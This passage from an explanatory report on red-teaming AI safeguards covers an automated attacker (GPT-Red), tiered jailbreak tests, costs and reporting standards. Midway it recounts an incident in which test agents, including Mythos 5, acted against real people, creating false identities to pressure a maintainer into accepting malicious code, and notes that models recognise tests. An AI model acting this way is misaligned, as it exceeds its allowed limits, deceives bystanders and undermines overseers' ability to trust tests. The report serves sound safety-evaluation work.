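| Access to the model | A limited number of queries, and no view of its internal workings | Realistic for a hosted model |
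| Feedback | Sometimes everything the model did after the attack, and often the probabilities it gave to each token | Very generous |
| Computing power | As much as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs after a model's initial training | Very generous |

Programs and other language models check the attacks, and GPT-Red gets no reward for an invalid one. For instance, an attack may have to match the format of a real tool response or stay below a certain length. Wallace and colleagues explain that without such checks, attack programs "cheat" by editing parts of the record that no real attacker could touch. The extra feedback speeds up a search that real attackers could also make, and the checks limit that search to attacks available to them.

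On scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red found a working attack in more cases than the human contestants did. Because GPT-Red's limits are written down, readers can tell that it did this by changing the sort of text an outsider might control, though with far more computing power than most outsiders have. The description doesn't fully specify what feedback GPT-Red had. It gets certain kinds only "sometimes" or "often", so anyone interpreting a particular success rate needs to know which kinds it had in that run.

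OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which then did well on a broad range of robustness tests. If GPT-Red now seldom beats GPT-5.6, that may be because GPT-5.6 was trained against it. Testing with an equally strong attacker not used in the training would provide better evidence of GPT-5.6's robustness.

### Several attackers and two comparisons

No single attacker can both represent ordinary misusers and find the weaknesses a specialist would, so a developer should use several attackers of increasing strength. These might be novices with public information, experienced jailbreakers with a full description of the defence, and a specialist team with attack programs. The results show roughly where the safeguard begins to fail. The novices may also try a simple trick that the specialists overlooked.

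Where possible, the groups of attackers should differ in only one power at a time. For example, a developer with 20 equally experienced jailbreakers can give a description of the filter to ten of them chosen at random. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of how much the filter relied on secrecy, though a rough one with so few people.

The same kinds of attacker should also try an undefended model and a deliberately weak safeguard. The undefended model shows whether anyone can get useful answers to the test requests. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the undefended model gives. The weak safeguard, such as a filter that only looks for a few keywords, shows whether the attackers can beat a poor defence. It is the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends.

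### Cost, scarce experts and gaming

All this costs much more than hiring one red team. A developer can save money by starting with the weakest attackers. If novices break the filter, any claim that it stops novices is already false, and the developer can repair it before bringing in specialists. For automated tests, AISI has released a free tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The developer has to set any such stopping rule before the test, since choosing it later would be another way to pick a convenient result.

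Money alone can't overcome the shortage of experts. Attack programs can do some of the searching, and a developer can learn more from each successful attack an expert finds. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing a successful jailbreak into several variants, giving them to different team members and testing how well patching works against each. But existing programs may not find new kinds of attack, so developers may still need experts to invent them.

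If the attacker is always the same, companies may also prepare only for that attacker, as the guards at one nuclear plant did. But nobody could compare results if the attacker changed every time, so testers can keep one attacker fixed and add another, chosen by outsiders, that the safeguard's designers know nothing about. GovAI also recommends that companies specify how their safeguards must become stronger as models give more help with biological misuse.

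None of these measures works if the company can quietly choose an attacker it expects to beat. Outside reviewers should therefore see the threat model before the test starts, so that they can object to it without knowing the result.

### When realistic powers make a test dangerous

Giving a red team some of the powers that real attackers have could hurt people outside the test. In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It let them use the open internet, because a capable human attacker could and because they needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do, not to test a safeguard. But the same danger arises whenever a red team uses AI agents as attackers.

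AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in ten of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

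Internet access was only one of the causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules to the agent. The agents had not been told to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI discovered the activity because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, adds that they weren't needed to complete the task.

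Internet access used to be standard in these cyber tests, but AISI now requires a specific justification for it. AISI is also adding finer controls on network traffic to its simulated networks, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Designers of future tests are to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

These restrictions make the tests less realistic. An agent that can reach only approved websites can't look up a newly reported software flaw or fetch an unusual tool, as a human attacker could. If the agent fails, the testers won't know whether it lacked the ability or just needed a website it couldn't reach. The testers can copy likely tools and documents into the closed network, but they have to guess what an attacker would look for.

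Testers can also simulate the outside world, as AISI did in September 2026 when it studied whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt similar attacks. But a model may notice that the people and websites are fake. Apollo Research warns that recent models have recognised tests and said so, which could make the results unreliable. Even when AISI used the real internet, it couldn't be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real.

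When giving the attacker a certain power could harm bystanders, withholding it is worth the loss of realism. Testers can report the restriction and estimate its effect, but they may not be able to undo the harm. Human red teams already accept such limits. For example, they aren't allowed to steal a customer's account, but the company can lend them one with a long and innocent history. When Clymer and colleagues estimate how long it takes to get round identity checks, they rely on expert judgement for the illegal methods that their team can't try.

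### An invented example

OpenAI has worked with government testers to attack its safeguards against biological misuse. The company and figures in this example are invented.

A company sells a chatbot with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. It wants to claim that fewer than 5% of lone novices with less than $30,000 could get past the filter in 40 hours. It chose 40 hours because its advisers estimate that nine in ten such people would give up sooner. Getting past the filter means obtaining answers to at least eight of ten test requests, with each answer at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's. Biosecurity specialists write the requests and grade the answers without knowing who obtained them. The company also decides to delay the release if anyone finds a method that novices can repeat within an hour.

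The test runs without account bans and involves three kinds of attacker. The novices have only public information. The experienced jailbreakers get a full description of the filter and a score after each try. The specialists get the same, plus attack programs and up to 200 hours as a team. The table shows how many attackers got past each version of the filter. The novices are different in each column.

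| Attacker | Undefended model | Keyword filter | Real filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, 40 hours each | 10 of 10 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 60 |
| Experienced jailbreakers, 40 hours each | not tested | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| One specialist team | not tested | succeeded in minutes | succeeded after 130 hours |

All 60 novices failed, so by the formula for clean results the upper bound on the novices' success rate is 4.9%, just low enough to support the claim. If one had succeeded, the bound would have been 7.7%, too high to support it. The results for the keyword filter show that the novices were trying and could beat a poor defence. The test included only ten experienced jailbreakers, so the success rate for such people could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the company can say only that some of them break the filter in less than 40 hours.

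The company then gives the specialists' written method to ten new novices, and nine of them get past the filter within an hour, so the original claim would become false as soon as the method leaked. As its own rule requires, the company delays the release and retrains the filter. The old method no longer works, and the specialists find no new one in another 200 hours. Because retraining may have weakened the filter elsewhere, the company repeats the main test with 60 new novices, and all of them fail. At $40 an hour, the two main novice tests alone cost $192,000, which is a lot for a start-up but little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

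The company publishes this result:

> None of 60 novices got past the current filter in 40 hours (the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 4.9%). Two of ten experienced jailbreakers who had a full description got past an earlier version within 40 hours. A specialist team broke that version in 130 hours, with a method that novices could repeat. After we retrained the filter, the same team failed to break it in a further 200 hours. The current filter refuses 0.3% of harmless biology questions. We did not test account bans, stolen accounts or attackers with training in biology.

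The specialists' last campaign is a single trial, so another attack method may well exist. The company therefore keeps a bounty open after release and will repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the filter.

### What every report should state

Companies differ in how much they disclose about their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a common reporting standard. Each contained useful details that the others lacked. Those reports covered tests of what models know about chemistry and biology. For a test of a safeguard, readers need to know at least:

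- the claim, the attackers it concerns, and the version of the system that the team attacked
- which safeguards were active and which the testers had switched off
- what the test attackers knew and could do, and where they were stronger or weaker than the real ones
- how many people or programs took part, and how much time, money and computing each used, including those who gave up
- the scoring rule, when the testers set it, and any later change
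- the results for every attacker, for the undefended model and for the weak safeguard, with their uncertainty
- how much effort it takes to repeat each successful method, and whether the developer has repaired the weakness
- how many harmless requests the safeguard refused
- who chose the attackers, and who paid them

The AI Security Institute suggests that developers share their full reasoning with suitable outside reviewers and publish a version with the sensitive parts removed. The public version should leave out the attack methods.
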